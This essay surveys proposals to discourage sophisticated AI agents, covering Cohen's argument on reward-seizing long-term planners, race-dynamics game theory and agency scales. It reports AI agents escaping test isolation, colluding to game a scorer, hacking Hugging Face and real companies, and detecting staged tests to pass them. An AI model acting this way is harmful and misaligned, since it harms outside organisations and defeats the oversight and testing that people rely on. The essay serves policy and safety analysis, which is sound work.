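# Discouraging the development of sophisticated AI agents through taboos, research funding and compute policy

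## What sophisticated AI agents are and why some want fewer built

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. The concept is old, but *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) traces the recent excitement about it to progress in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Agents now book travel, read email and schedule appointments for ordinary users (PBS, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

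Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want developers to build fewer sophisticated AI agents, meaning highly capable systems that can do a wide range of tasks and operate for long periods without human approval. They want developers to work instead on AI that leaves goals and decisions to people. They are not worried about an assistant that finds a flight and asks before paying.

### One experiment, several kinds of system

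The related terms are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same job. Suppose a laboratory needs a version of an enzyme that still works at high temperature. Someone has to plan and run an experiment: pick variants, make them, heat them, test which still work, and try again.

A narrow system does one task or one family of tasks. Here it might take the chemical sequence of a variant and return a predicted structure, and that is all it does. Tool AI can cover more ground. A scientist can ask it to draft a protocol, work out quantities or explain an odd reading, but the scientist sets the goal and takes every step that has consequences, such as ordering a reagent or starting a run. A non-agentic system predicts or explains without pursuing goals of its own, however capable it is. Given a description of the experiment, it returns the probability that each variant survives the heat, with an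 explanation. (The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a proposal of this kind.)

An agent given the instruction "find a variant that survives" selects variants, orders materials, sends commands to the instruments, reads the results and revises the plan, perhaps for weeks before anyone checks on it. Developers are already preparing for such agents. In a notice attached to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a first group of research laboratories a preview of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices.

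Superintelligence, by contrast, refers to a level of ability. It means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals define it differently. In the laboratory, such a system would outperform the entire staff on the enzyme and on nearly everything else. It could in principle be an agent or only a predictor.

The categories overlap. An agent can be narrow, because narrowness concerns the range of tasks a system does and agency concerns who picks the actions. Developers can also turn a question-answering language model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, software that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that people "added loops" that make the systems try again until they get it right.

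### The case against long-term planners

In April 2024, *Science* published a short paper by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* argues that some agents should not exist yet. It focuses on "long-term planning agents", its term for algorithms that produce plans and rank one above another when they predict that it will better serve a given goal over a long period. The central example is a reinforcement learning agent, which receives a numerical reward for some outcomes and is trained to earn more.

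Michael Cohen, the lead author, went through the reasoning in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. It builds on an earlier technical paper that he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and the conclusion applies only to agents that meet certain assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
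3. It does not rule out in advance that it could score highly by interfering with the physical process that delivers its reward.
4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly for it.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking control of human infrastructure.

Such an agent would probably find that seizing the source of its reward yields more reward than doing the job. After that, only an interruption could reduce its reward, and people are an obvious source of interruptions. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent could always use more energy and resources to lower it. Cohen thinks human extinction is a likely side effect. He also gives a two-line version of the argument, which he admits is not quite careful enough: very advanced reinforcement learners will be extremely good at maximising reward, and truly maximising reward requires eliminating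 threats to it.

A toy calculation shows why the long horizon matters. Say an agent earns one unit of reward a day until someone switches it off, and the chance of that at the end of each day is *q*. Over *T* days its expected total is (1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*)/*q*. With a horizon of ten days, cutting *q* from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from about 9.6 to just under 10, which is hardly worth any trouble. With a horizon of 1,000 days, the same cut raises it from 100 to about 632. Nobody has to program in a resistance to being switched off. (One of Cohen's own designs for a safer agent works by shortening the horizon: the period that counts towards reward ends before any information leaves a sealed room.)

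The other half of the case is that testers cannot safely find out whether a sufficiently capable agent would escape control. If they give it a real opportunity, it may succeed, and if they stage a fake one, it will detect the staging and behave well until release. Cohen expects staged tests to work for years on weaker agents and produce many encouraging published results, none of which would show how the first agent able to recognise a test would behave.

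The policy follows from both halves of the argument. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes the core proposal that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and that the resources needed to build them should be subject to "stringent controls". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls the argument compelling.

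Cohen conceded to the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planners would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", and that a ban would certainly catch some harmless systems. He would relax the ban as the science improves and exempt systems that purely imitate people. But he claims that nobody yet knows how to build an agent that could thwart human control and would choose not to.

The third assumption looks like the weakest. Cohen himself says it is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. If human development somehow produces creatures that mostly care about the world and not about the signal, some way of training AI might too. That possibility is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but it isn't much reason to be confident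 that the opposite is true.

In 2024 the argument was also about systems that did not exist. Cohen said the chatbots of the time were only technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and that their power came from imitating human text.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards on computers that were meant to have no route to the internet. The models found one and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

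OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total on the company's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been assigned to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. Within hours, they worked out a general way to fake the string. After that, they mostly tried to make the cheating pass. The most common reason for the attack in their logged reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

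According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string, so all this activity gained nothing. The paper also cites the difficulty of the test, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Anthropic then searched its own records, covering 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations. Here the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and a misconfiguration made that false. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

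- Opus 4.7, the oldest, extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Its logged reasoning eventually identified the target as real in all four runs, and it stopped in none of them.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Its log contains the observation that this would be a real attack on the real internet, and then a mistaken argument that the internet was simulated.
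- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Meta, too, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

These cases strengthen Cohen's argument about testing, since in each one the test itself was the hazard. The OpenAI agents' attempts to manipulate the scorer also look a lot like interference with the source of reward. The rest of the argument fits less well. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which a system intent on protecting its own reward would not be expected to do. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody has shown an agent trying to secure lasting control over people.

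The evidence is also incomplete. The outside inquiry covered agent behaviour between 7 and 13 July, dates OpenAI set, and did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning rewarded similar probing during a training run and says this may have contributed. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs cause such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

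OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and responded with stronger isolation and monitoring, and with slower development of capabilities if safeguards fall behind. Others wanted to go further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September there were bills in Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence.

### Those who reject the premise

Many security specialists blame the same events on human carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the breach, and that talk of autonomous models excuses the company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist in Amsterdam, similarly says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that a person decided to switch off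 the safeguards. Marcus told PBS that one agent had called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its log, and that a monitoring system should have been looking for such entries. A commentary in Lawfare adds that OpenAI's apology also advertised the power of its product.

These critics seem right about the negligence, but it explains only how the agents got out, not the attack. A program that predicts protein structures, left on the same badly sealed network, would have kept predicting protein structures. The criticism does weaken the case for building fewer agents, because if competent isolation and monitoring are enough, developers can keep building them. Cohen would presumably reply that containment, like staged tests, works only until an agent can defeat it.

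Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of the system. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people attribute agency during social interaction, and that the attribution can change with the observer and the legal setting. They warned, before the 2026 incidents, that calling models "agentic" can shift blame from developers onto the software. If they are right, inspecting a model won't reveal its agency, and any scale for measuring autonomy has to account for the setting too. They suggest a form of social licensing for purported agents. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want society to license very few.

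Some people reject the whole picture of runaway machines. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, as something that may transform society without being a separate species. A critic in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, disputes that intelligence is measurable, that self-improvement can accelerate without limit and that machines will develop goals of their own. These objections apply more to the superintelligence debate than to Cohen's argument. He identifies agents by whether they could escape control, so he doesn't need to measure intelligence. He also doesn't assume runaway self-improvement, and the agents he describes pursue a goal that their developers gave them.

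The same critic's point about benefits is harder to answer. AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help design the vaccine, and a ban might prevent both. More ordinary benefits could be lost too. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* describes agents for kidney medicine that would watch laboratory values, notice missing tests and organise patients' records, with a clinician confirming riskier actions. The enzyme laboratory could still find its variant with tool AI, but somebody would have to be there for every step. How much benefit a restriction would sacrifice depends on which agents it covers. The kidney agents, with their approval thresholds, are much less autonomous than the unsupervised long-term planner that Cohen has in mind.

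### Three levers

People who want fewer sophisticated AI agents have three main ways to discourage their development: taboos, research funding and compute policy. A taboo is a strong norm, a shared expectation that members of a group uphold through approval and disapproval. It makes people treat an act as unthinkable instead of weighing it case by case. If a taboo on building long-term planners took hold, an engineer with the skill, money and computers to build one would still decline, unless they did not care what colleagues thought.

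Through research funding, governments, foundations and companies decide whether a talented group spends the next five years on an agent that runs a laboratory or on a predictor that advises its scientists. Funding is the easiest measure to use because it doesn't require forbidding anything, but funding predictors does not by itself stop anyone from working on agents.

Compute policy limits developers' access to the computing power they need. Training and running the largest models takes a great deal of it, so a government that limits or allocates it can stop even a willing, well-funded developer. Cohen and his co-authors rely on this when they ask for controls on resources. In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested counting the arithmetic operations used to train a system as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. He called the measure crude, and it is, because the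 amount of computation used in training doesn't show whether the resulting system is an agent.

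## Why developers keep building agents: the logic of the race

A developer could accept every argument for building fewer agents and still keep building them, because if it holds back while its rivals carry on, it may lose customers, staff and influence without making agents much rarer. This pressure on each developer to go faster or take more risk because rivals might do so is called race dynamics, and taboos, research funding and compute policy all have to work against it. Its strength depends on what developers stand to gain and lose, which people disagree about.

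### How competition eats into precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the pressure with a simple mathematical model. *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

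Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's perfectly safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*, from the added risk in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

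So more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A high *µ* increases it, because when skill matters more than corner-cutting, teams gain less from it.

The results change when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up and the strong ones take fewer. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is Δ/*e* (again capped at 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team. It takes as many precautions as its lead can pay for. With *µ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

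| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

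The finding that knowledge is dangerous applies to knowledge of rivals' capabilities. It has no bearing on whether teams should be able to see that a rival is keeping a promise, because the teams in the model make none. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, mergers, building trust, and steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little benefit as ways out of the equilibrium. The last suggestion resembles the argument for narrow systems, since a developer of agents can often gain speed by removing a human approval step.

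The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to developers. In a LessWrong discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator. The objection seems right for everyday reliability, since customers would not want an agent that attacks the wrong company, but less so for rare failures that a customer would never see.

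### Two developers and a penalty

A regulator's effect is easier to study in a smaller game, where two developers each choose to build either narrow systems or agents. The payoffs are invented, and each cell in the table shows what a developer earns given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival builds narrow | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build narrow | 6 | 2 |
| Build agents | 8 | 4 |

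If its rival builds narrow systems, a developer gets 8 by building agents and 6 by building narrow systems. If its rival builds agents, it gets 4 by building agents and 2 by building narrow systems. Agents are better by 2 either way, so both developers build them and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both built narrow systems. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

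If a government penalises anyone who builds agents, an expected penalty above 2 makes narrow systems the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of detection, so a penalty of 10 works only if that chance is above 20%. A penalty of 4 needs a chance above 50%, and a penalty of 2 or less can't work even with perfect detection. When the penalty works, both developers get 6, so developers in a real prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds them both.

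A rule that binds only one developer can still let agents reach the market. Suppose the first developer faces an expected penalty of 3 for building agents and the second faces none. The first then builds narrow systems for a payoff of 2, while the second builds agents for a payoff of 8. The first developer is worse off than in the unregulated race, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against the rule or move abroad.

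Suppose instead that joint restraint is worth more, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more when nobody sells agents. If both developers build narrow systems, each now gets 9 instead of 6, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer that expects its rival to abstain prefers to abstain too, since 9 beats 8, but one that expects its rival to build agents should still build them, since 4 beats 2. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival abstains, the expected payoff is 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from building narrow systems and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from building agents. Narrow systems have the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above two-thirds.

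Two developers who both want restraint can therefore race because each is only 60% sure the other will hold back. An expected penalty of 1, too small to change the outcome in the original game, lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-third.

Agents may instead be so profitable that each developer earns 7 when both build them and 6 when both build narrow systems. Both developers would then prefer the outcome of the race, and any harm would fall on other people. They would gain nothing by agreeing to stop, and a penalty that deterred them would leave both poorer.

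### Whether racing pays

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that developers of very dangerous AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost one unit and the better-armed player takes the other's ten. If only one player builds weapons, that player gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

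Then she adds a chance that building destroys everything, whoever does it. If destruction is certain, building makes no sense even when the rival builds, because there is no prize. At 50%, building alone has an expected payoff of −1, both building gives −6 each, and abstaining while the other builds still gives −10, so the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. Her payoffs imply that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45%, a problem of trust between 45% and 90%, and no race above that. She says the parameters are made up, so these percentages are not estimates.

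*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, gives a more general condition for superintelligence. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from doom, and *q* the probability that whoever builds it loses control. Building alone is a bad bet when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, that is, when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post notes that several heads of AI companies have publicly given risks in this range, and concludes that a mutual halt is feasible by their own estimates.

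That formula leaves out the harm of losing to the rival, as the post emphasizes. The point is correct, but it makes cooperation look easier than it is, because that harm still determines how much trust the players need. Suppose *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If the harm of losing is 1, a player should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If the harm is 5, as it might be for someone who dreads a rival government's victory, the threshold rises to about 71%.

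A commenter on the post also argued that individual leaders have an enormous incentive to move fast, because fast progress might mean living indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The poster replied that most government decision-makers don't think about life extension, but conceded that heads of laboratories very well might.

Grace reports that friends tell her it matters who wins if there is any hope of surviving and the other side will build anyway, because the others may have worse values or less interest in safety. She modeled this in a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and capability, and each benefits partly from the other's safety work. In one example, uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into capability, and a player who puts everything into safety cuts its own chance of coming first from 50% to zero. The player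 should still put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, who is going to win. She thinks the spreadsheet models probably aren't very good, and the result depends heavily on half the safety work carrying over. It would not hold if the rival ignored published safety research.

Grace also answers an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that campaigns for caution mostly slow the people who listen to them and leave AI development to the reckless. She replies that this argument assumes "we" are one particular group. If the United States would slow down if it didn't fear China, then China is in a very good position to propose that both slow down. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she also argues that the AI itself may win such a race.

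This reasoning doesn't apply straightforwardly to agents in general. Grace and the LessWrong post discuss systems that could kill everyone, including their builders. An agent that runs an enzyme laboratory or handles a company's invoices will probably not do that, and if it goes wrong, most of the damage may fall on people other than its developers. Developers of the most dangerous long-term planners are plausibly in a stag hunt if they take the risk seriously. Developers of commercially useful agents just below that level seem closer to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, or even to the version in which they are happy to race.

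### What the companies say and do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt recounts the offer in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and sees no sign that companies can or will act on it. Hassabis may well mean it, but the offer requires nothing of him until others accept. It also doesn't show whether he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since mutual restraint beats mutual racing in both.

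In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. He wrote that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he thinks the American government would have to grant an antitrust exemption before competitors could even discuss such limits.

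Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that he also believes American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, or Chinese projects will pass them. This is almost exactly the leader's rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where safety equals the lead divided by enmity. He wants to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. In the model, a bigger lead increases safety, but if export controls also increase enmity, some of that benefit is lost.

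By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The word "undesirable" sets him apart from someone caught in a prisoner's dilemma, who wants everyone to stop but can't arrange it. Amodei wants the benefits of AI and thinks careful developers can have them.

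Companies' behavior before their rivals have moved is better evidence. In a strict prisoner's dilemma nobody pauses alone, yet OpenAI did so in September 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes this as "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), although smaller internal research continues and will make up some of the time. So the payoffs can't be as simple as in the table above. Amodei's account suggests one reason, which is that caution may attract talent, and this would offset some of the loss. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

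These are small sacrifices, however. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes six more generations of models for the sake of argument, and the waits would then total only twelve weeks.

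Both companies want common rules, as developers in a prisoner's dilemma should. Market leaders might also want such rules if they were harder on newcomers, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. In November 2025 OpenAI was already urging the leading laboratories to agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A year later OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, which sounds like the trust problem. But none of these proposals is a promise to stop building agents, and nobody has offered to stop conditionally either.

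### Three tests for a measure

Any measure to discourage agents has to change what developers gain by building them instead of narrow systems. In the first game that means closing a gap of 2, whether through fines, lost customers or grants. A grant of 3 to every developer that builds narrow systems makes them the better choice without forbidding anything. But a company could take the grant and build agents on the side, so the funder would still need a way to check what it builds.

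Developers therefore need to be able to see what their rivals are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, detection makes the penalty credible, and in the stag hunt it gives willing developers the confidence to hold back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see much of one another's AI projects now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Counting chips also doesn't show whether a developer is building a predictor or an agent. The evaluators Amodei proposes would see much more because they would be inside the company. Publishing capability scores is different, and in *Racing to the Precipice* that kind of openness usually makes things worse unless it comes with an agreement.

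The measure also has to apply to rivals, or at least to those close enough to take advantage. Penalizing only one of the two developers left that developer with a payoff of 2, while the other still filled the market with agents. The damage is smaller when the restrained developers are far ahead, because they lose only part of their lead. A national rule on developers with such a lead could therefore work until foreign competitors caught up.

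## Deciding which systems the restriction covers

Colleagues can uphold a norm only if they agree about who has broken it, and engineers need to know before starting a project whether it would break the norm. This is easy for some research norms. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, note that specialists in algorithmic fairness have united around treating the use of deep learning to predict criminality as off limits. A paper's title often shows that it breaks that norm, but it is much harder to tell whether a system is a sophisticated AI agent.

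A vague rule also makes racing more likely. In the stag hunt between two developers, each should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose a developer is certain that its rival will obey the rule, but sees a 40% chance that the rival thinks the rule permits its next product. The developer is then only 60% sure that the rival will hold back, so it should build agents, even though both would have kept a rule they understood the same way.

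The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants limits on superintelligence to be as unambiguous as possible so that countries can verify them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses computing power as a measurable stand-in for capability, but he acknowledges that clear limits are harder to set for systems short of superintelligence. Neither computing power nor perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, shows whether a system is an agent. Lawmakers can define a system by the harm it could cause, but engineers may not know in advance what that harm is. The remaining option is to define the restricted systems by agency itself, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

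### Who stays in control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model decides about what the program does. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. Their scale has five levels:

1. Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
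2. Router: the model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. Tool call: the model chooses a tool and what to feed into it.
4. Multi-step agent: the model decides what to do next and whether to continue, using functions that people have written.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

They argue that nobody should develop the fifth level. They reviewed products and research on agents and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Their most specific argument is that an agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching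 and only people cross-checking the warning systems discovered the error.

They report finding no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that agents become more helpful at each level. They also don't measure how often each kind of system does harm. Their reply to people who expect artificial general intelligence to need full autonomy, and to help with problems like climate change and hunger, is that humans should always keep some control, which mostly restates their position. Their security argument is still sound without their other arguments.

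Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from what is left for the user to do. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published, follows one request for a research report through five levels while keeping the model and its tools the same:

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code.
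2. Collaborator: they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it can't proceed, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and don't have to raise it whenever models improve. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

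They don't propose banning any level. They think the risks of the fifth level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment. The Hugging Face breach is a difficult case for that exception, because OpenAI believed its agents were in such an environment.

The user's role also doesn't show what the agent can affect. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses two scales, each with five levels, and explains why a developer can't set them separately. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the developer has to limit what the agent can affect to things it can handle alone.

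### Which properties matter

Chan and colleagues decline to say what is and isn't an agent. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human stepping in.
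- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as having agency, because the robots' actions affect only the product they are making.

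One proposal is that society could agree on a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. This would restrict only deployment, so a developer could still build such a system and sell it in other sectors. The proposal is a few sentences long and doesn't give the threshold or explain how to combine four characteristics into one level of agency. Without those details, a hospital couldn't tell whether the rule allows a given agent.

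Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can do many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it was not deliberately trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.

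The rules get stricter the more of the three properties a system has. A developer needs no permission to train a system that is strong in only one. If the system is strong in two, the developer must register the training and pass independent safety audits before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training begins. Aguirre would ban only the systems that also exceed a cap on computing power. He would apply strict liability to systems with all three properties, so their developers would pay for harm even if nobody proved they were at fault. Systems that are weak, narrow or "passive" would be exempt from this liability.

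This has the advantage of leaving most useful systems outside the restriction. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so the existing rules for cars would still apply. Aguirre makes an exception for dangerous subjects such as virology, where he thinks an expert system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside the language model. They divide it into preference rigidity (how consistent the system's preferences are across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal after setbacks).

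Their method would use probes, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. One probe would measure a trait such as persistence. A second would supply a direction *v* in which to shift the numbers, *h*. The software would replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, adjusting *α* until the measurement reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". Regulators could set different limits for different industries, plus a ceiling above which development or deployment must stop, much as they set emission standards. The paper doesn't propose values for any of these limits.

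### Five systems compared

The table applies each line to five systems. The Go engine plays only Go. The chat assistant uses a leading model but can only write text. The coding agent plans its own work and asks a programmer before running each command. The last agent gets a goal and works for days without asking anyone. Aguirre classifies some systems of these kinds. The other entries follow from the published criteria, though some of them are debatable.

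| System | Four characteristics of agency | Control of the program | User's role | Strong autonomy, generality or intelligence | Probes inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Low on directness and planning | Level 1 | Operator | Intelligence | Do not apply |
| Go engine | High on all but directness | Level 3 or lower | Observer, if it plays alone | Intelligence | Do not apply |
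| Chat assistant without tools | Low on directness, mixed on the rest | Level 1 | Operator | Generality and intelligence; also autonomy if a scaffold is easy to add | Unknown |
| Coding agent that asks approval | High on all but directness | Level 5, or lower if approval counts as a constraint | Approver | Generality and intelligence; also autonomy if approval is easy to switch off | Unknown |
| Agent that runs for days with internet access | High on all four | Level 5 if it writes and runs code, otherwise level 4 | Observer | All three | Probably high |

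None of the sets of criteria put the protein predictor near the top or the long-running agent near the bottom, but the rankings of the systems in between vary widely. The Go engine matches the coding agent on the four characteristics, since it plans far ahead towards a goal and nobody tells it which moves to play. But its actions affect only the game, so Chan and colleagues would presumably exempt it for the same reason as the factory robot.

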